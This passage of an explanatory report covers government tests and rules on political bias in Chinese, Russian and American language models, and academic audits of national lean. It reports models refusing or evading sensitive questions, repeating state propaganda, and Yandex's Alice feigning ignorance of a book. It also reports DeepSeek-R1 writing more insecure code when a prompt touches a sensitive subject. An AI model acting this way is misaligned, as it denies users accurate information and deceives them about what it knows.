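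Since then, CAISI has focused on other risks. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. The CAISI *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers capabilities, cyberattacks, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but does not test for Party narratives. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with its British counterpart, does not test for them either. CAISI's published narrative scores therefore describe models from 2025, though academic audits cover some newer ones.

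### Device bans, buying rules and American alternatives

Governments first restricted DeepSeek on their own computers. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government systems in early 2025, both citing information security. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order names only DeepSeek, so an agency could comply by switching to Qwen, although Qwen3-Next-80B also repeated Party talking points in CAISI's test.

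Some members of Congress want a wider rule. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill that Select Committee chairman John Moolenaar and others introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from using AI made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. In November 2026 the two chairmen were still asking for such a ban. According to Bot Mutiny, they want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems and contractors' work for the government, with a narrow waiver, and out of the most sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They do not propose to stop Airbnb or DoorDash from using Qwen.

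Several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations address the difficulty of knowing which model a product contains. They include a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. With such a list, Anysphere's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 had a Chinese base. The chairmen also want the government to test Chinese models systematically. If the tests included political questions, they would fill a gap in CAISI's recent evaluations.

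Remler also wants models tested, and sooner. He proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release and set security tests for cloud companies that offer such models. He also proposes that the State Department hold monthly meetings with allies. In June 2026 he complained that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all late. A 72-hour deadline suits an automatic test such as the 190 questions better than a search for hidden behaviour, which could take months.

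On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese AI. Bot Mutiny, citing a House report's account of the advisory, says the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This accusation of theft complicates the accusation that Chinese models carry Party positions, because a model trained on ChatGPT's or Claude's answers may have picked up some American assumptions along with the skills.

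Washington has also begun to promote American open-weight models, reasoning that companies will keep choosing Chinese ones until they have an equally cheap alternative. Two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones moved forward in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the USCC, a congressional commission on China, had argued that China has fully committed to the open-source approach.

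A good American open-weight model would address both dependence on China and Party narratives without banning anything. But for customers outside the United States, it would replace a Chinese lean with whatever lean American models have.

### Washington's own test of ideology

The US government also sets ideological requirements for the models it buys, including American ones. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model's answers to be accurate and to indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires the model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers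 unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

One example the order gives of what Trump wanted to stop is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. An agency may accept a vendor's system prompt, specifications or test results as evidence of compliance and does not have to demand the model's weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules and failed to correct the violation, the vendor pays for removing the model.

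This resembles the tests that American officials criticise, with some large differences.

| | Which models | What examiners look for | What happens to a model that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's content rules | Every chatbot offered to the public | Violations of core socialist values and other listed dangers | It may not launch |
| Russia's values check | Those seeking "sovereign" or "national" status | Compliance with traditional values; procedure still to come | It gets no status or state support |
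| US neutrality order | Those that federal agencies buy | Inaccuracy and partisan "dogmas" | The vendor can lose the contract |
| CAISI's narrative test | Those that CAISI selects | Chinese Party talking points | Bad publicity |

A defender of the order would point to the second column. An American company can sell a model with any political slant to anyone except the federal government, a freedom Chinese companies don't have. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The order also asks for neutrality, whereas the Chinese rules ask developers to uphold a particular set of values.

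Examiners can disagree about what counts as "neutrality". The order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts that make up DEI. Suppose a federal health official asks a model why black Americans die younger than white Americans, and the model cites research on discrimination in housing and medical care. One examiner might pass the answer as truth-seeking, while another might fail it as dogma. Russian examiners will have the same trouble with their list of traditional values. An official list of suspect ideas gives whoever applies it a lot of power, even when the list is short and the stated aim is balance.

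The order may also influence models outside government. Developers prefer not to maintain a separate version for each customer, so a company that wants federal contracts might adjust the model that everybody uses. This pressure would be much weaker than China's rules, since the company can decline the contract. The order also doesn't address a private owner's influence over a model that agencies don't buy. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) pairs an American model with a Chinese one in its title.

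### Replies from China and from the models' users

Chinese officials have not denied that they control their models' political answers. Asked about the American tests, embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said China was building an AI governance system "with distinct national characteristics" that balances development and security, according to The Standard. The Chinese government has objected much more strongly to the accusation of theft. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of smearing Chinese companies and called its threats of sanctions a typical form of "AI hegemony".

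Some Western developers think the accusation about values is true but unimportant. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views, that its makers must obey Chinese censorship law, and that none of this is a security vulnerability. He is right that CAISI's summary lists two different kinds of problem together. A company that never discusses politics can be harmed by a model that leaks passwords when an attacker hijacks it, but not by one that gives Beijing's version of the Vietnam war.

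Hartford's account of the cause is less convincing. If Chinese data explained the lean, two versions of R1 released four months apart should have had similar scores, but the later one scored nearly three times as high in Chinese. Hartford is also wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight, though he could fairly object that it left out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral.

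CrowdStrike, an American security firm, found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned a subject that the Party probably considers sensitive, according to Remler. A company's programmer could trigger these flaws without asking a political question, for example by mentioning that a customer is based in Tibet. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make it worse at any task that touches on them, so the result does not show that DeepSeek introduced the flaws deliberately.

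Companies have kept choosing models on price and performance. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in uses that each cost at least $5,000 in computing. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb uses a customised Qwen model to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has posted publicly about its use of Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7, according to Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*.

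An unnamed State Department spokesperson told CNBC that Chinese models are "designed to advance Beijing's narratives, censor dissent and reflect CCP ideology and values". Even if that is correct, a company could reasonably decide that it makes no difference when a model summarizes a complaint about a broken boiler. Where the bias does affect routine work, the effects are likely to be small and easy to miss. For example, an Airbnb assistant that wrote "Taiwan, China" in a message to a host in Taipei would be repeating Beijing's position in an ordinary booking. Airbnb could test whether its own assistant does this.

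Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the worries in the summer of 2026 and said that excellent open-source models "should be used". Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes him and notes that an industry letter of 27 July in support of open-weight models avoided mentioning China. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, whoever made them, so Huang has a commercial interest in their use. American developers that lose customers to Qwen and Kimi would gain commercially from a ban.

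## The objection that loyalty claims serve censorship and protection

Critics of the governments, like critics of Huang, ask who gains. Officials who warn about foreign models may gain control over what citizens read, customers for domestic companies, or an advantage over a rival power. Such motives would not make the officials' claims false or invalidate CAISI's scores. But they can explain why a government picks one remedy over another, and the critics' arguments are mostly about remedies.

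### Values that the government defines

A government that protects national values from foreign models also decides what those values are. Critics conclude that checking models against those values merely extends existing speech restrictions to a new medium.

For its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. None of the three gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it began one, but the whole text vanished as Liu's name started to appear, apparently because a filter was checking the answer as it was generated.

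The critics' best example is a domestic health scandal that had little to do with foreign ideology. In July 2025, news broke in China that hundreds of children had lead poisoning from food containing industrial pigments. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about the scandal, it replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health, and it was equally vague about who was responsible. Officials defend the content rules as a barrier against hostile forces, but here the chatbot gave no clear answer to a question that the children's parents might ask. Reporters Without Borders chose sensitive subjects and gave examples instead of counts, so its tests don't show how often users get such answers.

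Since 1 March 2026, a Russian law has banned films and online video that "discredit" traditional values, using the same 2022 list as the AI law. Anyone may complain about a work online, and if an expert council agrees, the platform has 24 hours to remove the work (Bondarev, 2026, *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values" restrictions to online audiovisual content*). Platforms began cutting material before the law took effect. One cropped drug scenes out of the film *Anora*, and another removed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from a Russian series, though it is hard to see which of the 17 listed values his appearance would discredit.

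The test for language models may be more precise. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) cites a Vedomosti report that the digital ministry is drafting the test with the FSB and FSTEC. Developers would disclose their models' architecture and filters, accredited laboratories would question the models and try to bypass their safeguards, and the ministry would make the final decision. Officials plan to turn the list of values into a benchmark with the industry's help. That would give developers more certainty than film distributors have, though they would still have reason to be cautious. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reports that Yandex's assistant Alice, when asked about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel that the authorities accuse of "LGBT influence", usually replies that it doesn't know enough about the book, although indirect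 questions can draw out some of what it knows.

Former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of Russia's Human Rights Council have criticized Russian models too, calling them liberal and unpatriotic, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*. If foreign influence was the problem, critics can fairly ask why a model that a state bank built in Moscow still isn't loyal enough. An official might answer that the model learned its liberalism from foreign text. The Center overstates its case when it says the law programs models "at the mathematical level" to reject unwelcome information, since the government has not yet adopted the test.

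The governments' best reply is that every model reflects somebody's choices. Russia's digital ministry said in March 2026 that its proposals would "help protect citizens from covert manipulation", as Osborn reported for Reuters. Leaving those choices to foreign companies does not guarantee free speech. *An Export We Don’t Want*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, and 14 per cent of such requests about countries that don't.

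This reply establishes that someone has to choose, but not that one choice should bind every developer in a country. A user who dislikes what ChatGPT says about a king can try Gemini. Thailand punishes criticism of its monarchy. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, published by Just Security and written by researchers at the democracy group Freedom House, predicts that models will carry the same restrictions if their developers yield to government pressure in Thailand. A Thai user who switched from one such model to another would still face those restrictions.

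### Shelter for domestic firms

A rule about values can also keep out better foreign products. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe Russia's law as a bargain in which developers meet the state's requirements in return for support and possibly a protected market. The main developers are Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the phone company MTS, all of which depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. According to bne IntelliNews, Kasperskaya also said the law would cement a monopoly for Sber and Yandex. She lobbies for the wider Russian IT sector, which has its own interest in the law.

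Russia's decision to drop its ban on foreign models may still be consistent with protectionism. Yandex built its models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, so a ban would have hurt Yandex. A country that wants to protect its carmakers often lets in foreign steel and taxes foreign cars. Russia's law similarly lets a company build on an open-weight model such as Qwen and sell the result to ministries that may not be allowed to use Qwen itself.

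Protection from competition has not obviously made Russian technology companies stronger. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, points to VK, the owner of Russia's main social network, whose shares lost more than 80 per cent of their value in five years despite state support and little competition. The war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists also hurt VK, so protection alone does not explain its decline.

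American critics make the same accusation at home. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China put "Build the American Alternative" first among their five groups of recommendations, ahead of finding out which models companies run. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites a source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies proposed a new way to ban open-source models every three to five months. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied that his company wanted protection from competition and said he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models.

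Opponents of a ban also have a commercial interest. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) notes that companies such as Replit, which sell services built on other people's models, benefit when those models are cheap and easy to customise. Since both sides stand to profit, it is more useful to ask whether a narrower measure would deal with the stated danger than to ask who gains. If the danger is that a government chatbot will repeat Party positions, a rule for government chatbots is enough, and banning Qwen from a company's billing software mainly helps Qwen's competitors.

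States can reply that the market serves small languages poorly. A company in California has little reason to spend millions on a language with three million speakers, so a public subsidy may be the only way to get a good model. Local developers may also know more about local life. The Freedom House researchers cite an experiment in which the research lab Gazzetta found that DeepSeek had more information about Chinese labour organising than ChatGPT or Gemini did. But DeepSeek also suppressed the subject more aggressively, which made that information less helpful to users.

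This defence works much better for Qatar or Estonia than for Russia, China or the United States, whose languages are among the best supplied in the world. It also justifies paying for a domestic model but not banning others. If the domestic model handles the language better, many people will choose it without a ban.

### When defence looks like attack

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) applies the idea to China and the United States. ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders fear both that China was falling behind and that the technology threatened their ideology and the regime's security. They regulated generative AI while pushing to improve their own. DeepSeek's success then alarmed Washington, and the race between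 the two countries intensified.

Open-weight models make this dilemma worse. Beijing can describe its content rules as a domestic matter, since they apply to chatbots that serve the public in China. But a developer that trains a model to meet those rules may publish the same weights worldwide, and an American official who finds the Party's account of Taiwan in them sees propaganda on American servers. Washington's restrictions, in turn, look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back, even if nobody on either side intends an attack.

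Restrictions may also strengthen the rival they are meant to contain. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, notes that three years of chip export controls did not create a lasting gap between American and Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Lawfare suggests that the controls sped up China's progress. They may have, but low prices would explain much of the shift on OpenRouter even without the controls.

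A government can reply to Zeng that foreign developers are not accountable to local voters. A Kenyan citizen can vote against a minister who mismanages a national model, but has no say over OpenAI or the White House. American policy in 2026 partly supported this reply. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that Anthropic had to halt its activities for two weeks after an export restriction, and that its Fable 5 model was still unavailable on 1 July. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on such a model would have had good reason to look for a local one, whatever the model's politics.

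The reply is weaker where local voters have little say. Russians can't easily vote out the officials who will define the values test. The Russian programme also goes beyond defence. The Atlantic Council points out that the AI law makes promotion abroad an official aim, and that Sberbank is courting governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A buyer could ask for a system that suppresses opposition content or labels protests as security threats.

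Governments may adopt the language of sovereignty from one another. Asmolov (2026), in *The rise of AI sovereignty*, analyses Putin's public statements and argues that they encourage other governments to treat AI as a question of security and survival instead of rights. He uses the Soviet idea of reflexive control, which means shaping an opponent's perceptions so that he acts as you want. Putin's speeches alone cannot show that anyone followed his lead, and European governments had their own reasons for wanting digital independence, including their disputes with the second Trump administration. Asmolov accepts that poorer countries have legitimate concerns and wants to distinguish these from Russian influence.

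### The pluralist view

Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral model can exist, because they regard neutrality as culturally defined. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks a democracy should let opposing views compete openly instead of pretending to be neutral. On this view, variety among models is healthy, and the danger is that a few models will dominate. Both the governments and many of their critics would dislike this position.

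They therefore warn regulators that, because neutrality is so ill defined, laws requiring it are open to political abuse and can curtail freedom of speech and information. They would rather governments prevent monopolies and make developers disclose the choices that shape a model's ideology. They also accept that their findings may lead governments to support home-grown models, especially for languages with little digital text.

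Calling an AI system "objective" can serve a political programme. In July 2025 Sergei Glazyev, who heads the secretariat of the union between Russia and Belarus, announced a joint AI system that would provide "objective information". Officials also said it would rest on traditional values, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in 'Traditional Values'* (2025). Trump's order on neutrality carries a milder risk of serving a political programme.

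One weakness of pluralism is that competition between models helps only people who use more than one, and most people probably don't compare answers. Pluralism also requires some shared facts. Whether Liu Xiaobo deserved his Nobel Prize is a matter of values, but he did win it, so a model's list of laureates that omits him is wrong in every culture.

### Dugin's complaint

The Russian philosopher Dugin attacks Russia's national models from an ultranationalist position. He argues that AI carries a Western way of thinking in its structure, and that Russia cannot build its own until it knows what its civilisation is. He calls GigaChat and similar products "cloned versions of ChatGPT" with a few restrictions added "to please the authorities", a charge that a liberal critic of the Kremlin could also make.

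Dugin has a point about the restrictions, but his claim about structure is much harder to assess because he doesn't say what in a model's design is Western, or what answer would prove that a model was free of it. His ally Konstantin Malofeev has been more specific. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, Malofeev called in December 2025 for an AI trained on Orthodox texts, a 16th-century book of household rules and Dugin's works. These would make up a tiny part of the text that a competitive model needs, so most of it would have to come from other sources.

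Dugin's complaint also shows why official lists of values tend to grow. A model could pass the ministry's test and still look foreign to him, and the government would then face pressure to tighten the test.

### A small democracy and a disputed war

A hypothetical democracy of three million people fought a larger neighbour in the 1990s. Its parliament pays for a model in the national language and asks the developers to use the country's official account of the war, which calls it an invasion. The neighbour says it was rescuing a persecuted minority. Independent investigators found that the democracy's army killed civilians in one village, but the official account leaves this out.

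The governments' replies are strongest in this case. No company was likely to build this model, voters can replace the parliament, and foreign models may well repeat the neighbour's version because the neighbour has published far more text. The charge of protectionism hardly applies while parliament only pays for the model, though it would apply if schools had to use it. Zeng's argument is still a reason to expect trouble, because the neighbour may fund a rival model and offer it free across the border.

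The pluralist sees a danger in the same scarcity that justifies the subsidy, because if nobody else makes a good model in this language, the official account has no competitor. Elections don't fully solve this, since the dead villagers' relatives may belong to a minority that is always outvoted.

Calling the war an invasion seems acceptable if the model identifies this as the national account and explains the neighbour's view when a user asks. Countries often choose their own names for wars, and a reader who knows both names loses no information. Hiding the killings seems unacceptable, even if a majority voted to omit them, because a citizen who asks what happened in the village and gets an evasive answer is denied a fact about her own country.

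### What separates protecting a culture from controlling speech

Legal penalties matter most to this objection because a fine or a ban removes a viewpoint instead of adding one, as a subsidy does. A comparison of AI laws by the think tank The Future of Free Speech ranked the United States as the most protective of speech and China as the least. In the invented country, parliament would go from supporting culture to controlling speech if it punished a university for releasing a model that gave a different history of the war.

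Users also need a real choice between rival models. If ten chatbots must all pass the same political test, users have little more choice than they would with one. Russia's law leaves most foreign models legal, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already inaccessible from Russian internet addresses, T-invariant reports.

Openness helps users allow for a model's slant, but it does not make a restriction harmless. China's published content rules are still censorship. A stricter disclosure standard would cover the specific choices behind a model: which texts the developers left out, what they told the raters, and which questions the filter blocks. DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer Reporters Without Borders' questions about their data and moderation. The Freedom House researchers also want governments to assess the effects on human rights and let affected communities comment. In the invented country,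 those communities would include the villagers' relatives.

Outsiders must be able to check all this without the government's permission. Russia's state-accredited laboratories can tell the ministry whether a model meets its benchmark, but they have little reason to publish what information the model withholds. The spring draft of the Russian law would have barred users from trying to bypass a model's built-in controls, so an independent auditor who rephrased a blocked question to find out what information the model contained would have risked breaking that rule.

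## Do models favour the country that made them?

Researchers outside government have audited language models from several countries, and their results partly support the governments' claims. Chinese models favour Beijing's positions on subjects politically sensitive in China, most strongly when users write in Chinese. The evidence that American, French or Russian models favour their own countries is mixed. No audit has found a hidden allegiance in any model, but almost none of the audits could have detected one.

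### Subjects that are sensitive in China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on Chinese social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

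When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The results for errors were less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example if it failed to say that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 per cent for the American models, but Baichuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the American models. Some wrong answers disputed the premise of the question. Wei Jingsheng is a democracy activist, but one Chinese model replied that no official information identified him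 as one. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That may be an ordinary hallucination, since models often generate false biographies of people who appear rarely in their training data, but censorship may be the reason there is little text about Liu.

Chinese models might refuse more often because they are less capable, or because their customers want something different. To check, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the questions, on subjects that people can read about on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these questions. Asking in English lowered refusals, but the language made less difference than the model's origin. Pan and Xu add that such a comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

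The Estonian intelligence report on DeepSeek prompted CEIAS, a Bratislava think tank, to test whether the same habits affect answers about other countries. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a CEIAS researcher asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, on topics from cuisine to the treatment of protesters. The researcher analysed the 160 answers about Taiwan separately from the 5,760 about the other 36 countries. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 according to how far material about China had displaced material about the country in question.

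Just under a tenth of the English answers (551) scored 2 or 3. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the Communist Party's leadership and China's peaceful development. Answers varied with the subject of the question but not with the country's relations with Beijing. Kimi switched to official messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about one in four, while questions about food and geography usually got normal answers, except when they concerned Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Alibaba's Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

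CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and tested no American or European models for comparison. The missing comparison matters less than usual, because an American model is unlikely to answer a question about Australia by praising the Chinese Communist Party. The researcher also sent the questions through OpenRouter, whose hosting companies may add their own instructions, so it is uncertain whether the downloaded weights alone would give the same answers.

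### When the language matters more than the maker

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), Lim and Röttger tried to separate the effect of a model's origin from that of the prompt's language. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and combined each with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts, which they tested on two American models and two Chinese ones. They chose Google's Gemini to classify each text as supportive, critical or neutral towards the subject because it agreed best with human annotators on 500 sample texts.

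The table adds up their figures for the issues that concern China. The remaining texts were neutral, apart from a few refusals.

| Model | Supportive, in English | Critical, in English | Supportive, in Chinese | Critical, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 11% | 33% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 12% | 40% | 22% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 16% | 34% | 38% | 15% |
| Qwen3 (China) | 13% | 27% | 39% | 11% |

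In English, all four models criticised China more often than they supported it, and DeepSeek was about as critical as GPT-4o-mini. In Chinese, every model except Llama was more supportive than critical. GPT-4o-mini, an American model, was more favourable to China in Chinese than either Chinese model was in English.

If two students in Singapore ask GPT-4o-mini, an American model, to outline a report on Xi Jinping's approach to governance, one in English and the other in Chinese, the English outline will probably be neutral and the Chinese one supportive. If the first student switched to Qwen, a Chinese model, and kept writing in English, her outline would probably be somewhat more favourable to Xi, but the change would be smaller than if she had kept GPT-4o-mini and switched to Chinese.

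Lim and Röttger measured such changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the proportions of supportive, neutral, critical and refused texts in two groups, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M). It is zero when the two groups have the same proportions and increases the more they differ. The table gives their figures for four of the issues.

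| Issue | Effect of changing the language | Effect of changing the maker's country |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's approach to governance | 0.224 | 0.088 |
| China's handling of Covid-19 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.167 | 0.414 |
| The treatment of Uyghurs | 0.172 | 0.467 |

Across all 60 issues, language had a slightly larger average effect than the maker's country (0.066 against 0.056). Lim and Röttger write in their summary that language dominates on sovereignty and human rights, but in their own figures for Tibet and the Uyghurs, the maker's country had the larger effect. The Chinese government enforces its position on these two subjects especially strictly, so it makes sense that the maker matters most there. Pan and Xu chose many of their questions for the same kind of sensitivity, which may explain why they found that the maker's country had a larger effect than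 language.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked 11 models about disputes between the United States and China. All 11 gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English. The average shift in Portuguese was only about a seventh as large, so the effect does not seem to come simply from using a language other than English.

These results weaken the Chinese academics' complaint about ChatGPT, because a user who writes to an American model in Chinese is likely to get a more favourable account of China than an American gets in English. The results also complicate the American complaint, as CAISI's scores did, because the behaviour is weakest in English. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and argues that the language of the prompt amplifies it. This is one of several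 possible explanations.

### American, French and Russian models

American models also favour their own country in some tests. Lim and Röttger found that, on issues concerning the United States, the American models wrote supportive texts in English about 21 or 22 per cent of the time, compared with 13 or 14 per cent for the Chinese models. GPT-4o-mini was critical in about 10 per cent of its texts, Llama in 18 per cent and the two Chinese models in 19 per cent. The difference between the groups is modest, and it does not establish which group describes American policy more fairly.

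Guey and colleagues found that American models favoured their home country less than Chinese models did. On a scale from −2 (most pro-Chinese) to +2 (most pro-American), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75, and all scored below zero. The five American models averaged +0.12, though Google's Gemini scored slightly below zero. Half of the questions were in Mandarin, which made every model's answers more pro-Chinese, so the American models must have averaged above +0.12 in English alone.

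The results also varied by subject. On Taiwan, the American models averaged +0.82 and the Chinese ones −0.68. On the dominance of the dollar, both groups sided with China to almost the same degree. An official could therefore support a claim that American models are loyal to Washington by asking about Taiwan and leaving out the dollar.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) asked four models in March 2025 to rate six world leaders on economic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping much higher than the models from OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral. Yet it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. When asked about countries in English, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest and Russia and China lowest,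 although the other models rated Russia and China even lower.

The models' ratings did not simply match the views of their owners or governments. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok gave Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, a very high rating while Elon Musk, who controls Grok's developer, xAI, was publicly attacking him. Chang and colleagues suggest that many of the models' views come from Western news coverage, which could also explain DeepSeek's ratings.

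Buyl and colleagues found the largest gaps in how models assessed political figures when they compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. A user in Beijing and a user in Boston would experience roughly this difference. But the comparison combines the effects of the model's origin and the prompt's language, and Lim and Röttger's results suggest that language accounts for much of the difference.

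Studies of Russian models disagree sharply. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models short, neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two national accounts. The models could choose either account, call both correct or reject both. Sber's GigaChat-Max chose the American account over the Chinese one 71 per cent of the time, and over the Soviet one 64 per cent. The researchers work at Russian institutes, and one works in Sber's AI division, so they had little reason to make GigaChat look pro-American. Their result makes it easier to understand why Medvedev complained that Russian models are unpatriotic.

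Yandex's assistant Alice behaved very differently in an audit by the Policy Genome project. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports how six chatbots answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One question was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre at Bucha. In Russian, Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers, while in English it mostly refused to answer. GigaChat and Alice come from different companies, and the tests also differed. Salnikov and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about past conflicts, and their published prompt is in English. Alice was answering as a consumer product, in Russian, about a war on which Russian law punishes dissent.

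In the same audit, DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but it endorsed Kremlin positions in two of its seven Russian answers (29 per cent) and gave misleading facts in another (14 per cent) (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). Seven answers are a small sample, but a Chinese model that repeats Russian positions mainly in Russian is more likely to be reflecting the Russian text it was trained on than showing loyalty to Beijing.

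The four American chatbots never endorsed propaganda outright and were accurate in 86 to 95 per cent of their answers. Models from countries at war don't always favour their own side. When Russia Matters informally compared several countries' chatbots in July 2026, a Ukrainian one answered that Russia had the advantage in the war.

### How an audit can mislead

A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads can look biased, so Guey and colleagues tested each claim in two opposite wordings. For example, one version was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other swapped "preserve" and "undermine". Agreeing with the first counts as pro-American and agreeing with the second as pro-Chinese. If "agree" is worth 1 point, a model that agrees with both gets +1 and −1, which average to 0, while a model that agrees with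 the first and disagrees with the second gets +1 both times.

Mistral's model agreed with statements more than any other model did, so an audit that asked each question only one way could have reported almost any bias for it, depending on the wording. With both versions included, its average was 0.05, close to neutral. Qwen's answers moved just as much when the wording was reversed, but its average was −0.73, which shows a pro-Chinese lean. The study's weakness is its narrow range of subjects, since all 19,712 answers concern the same seven statements and their reversals.

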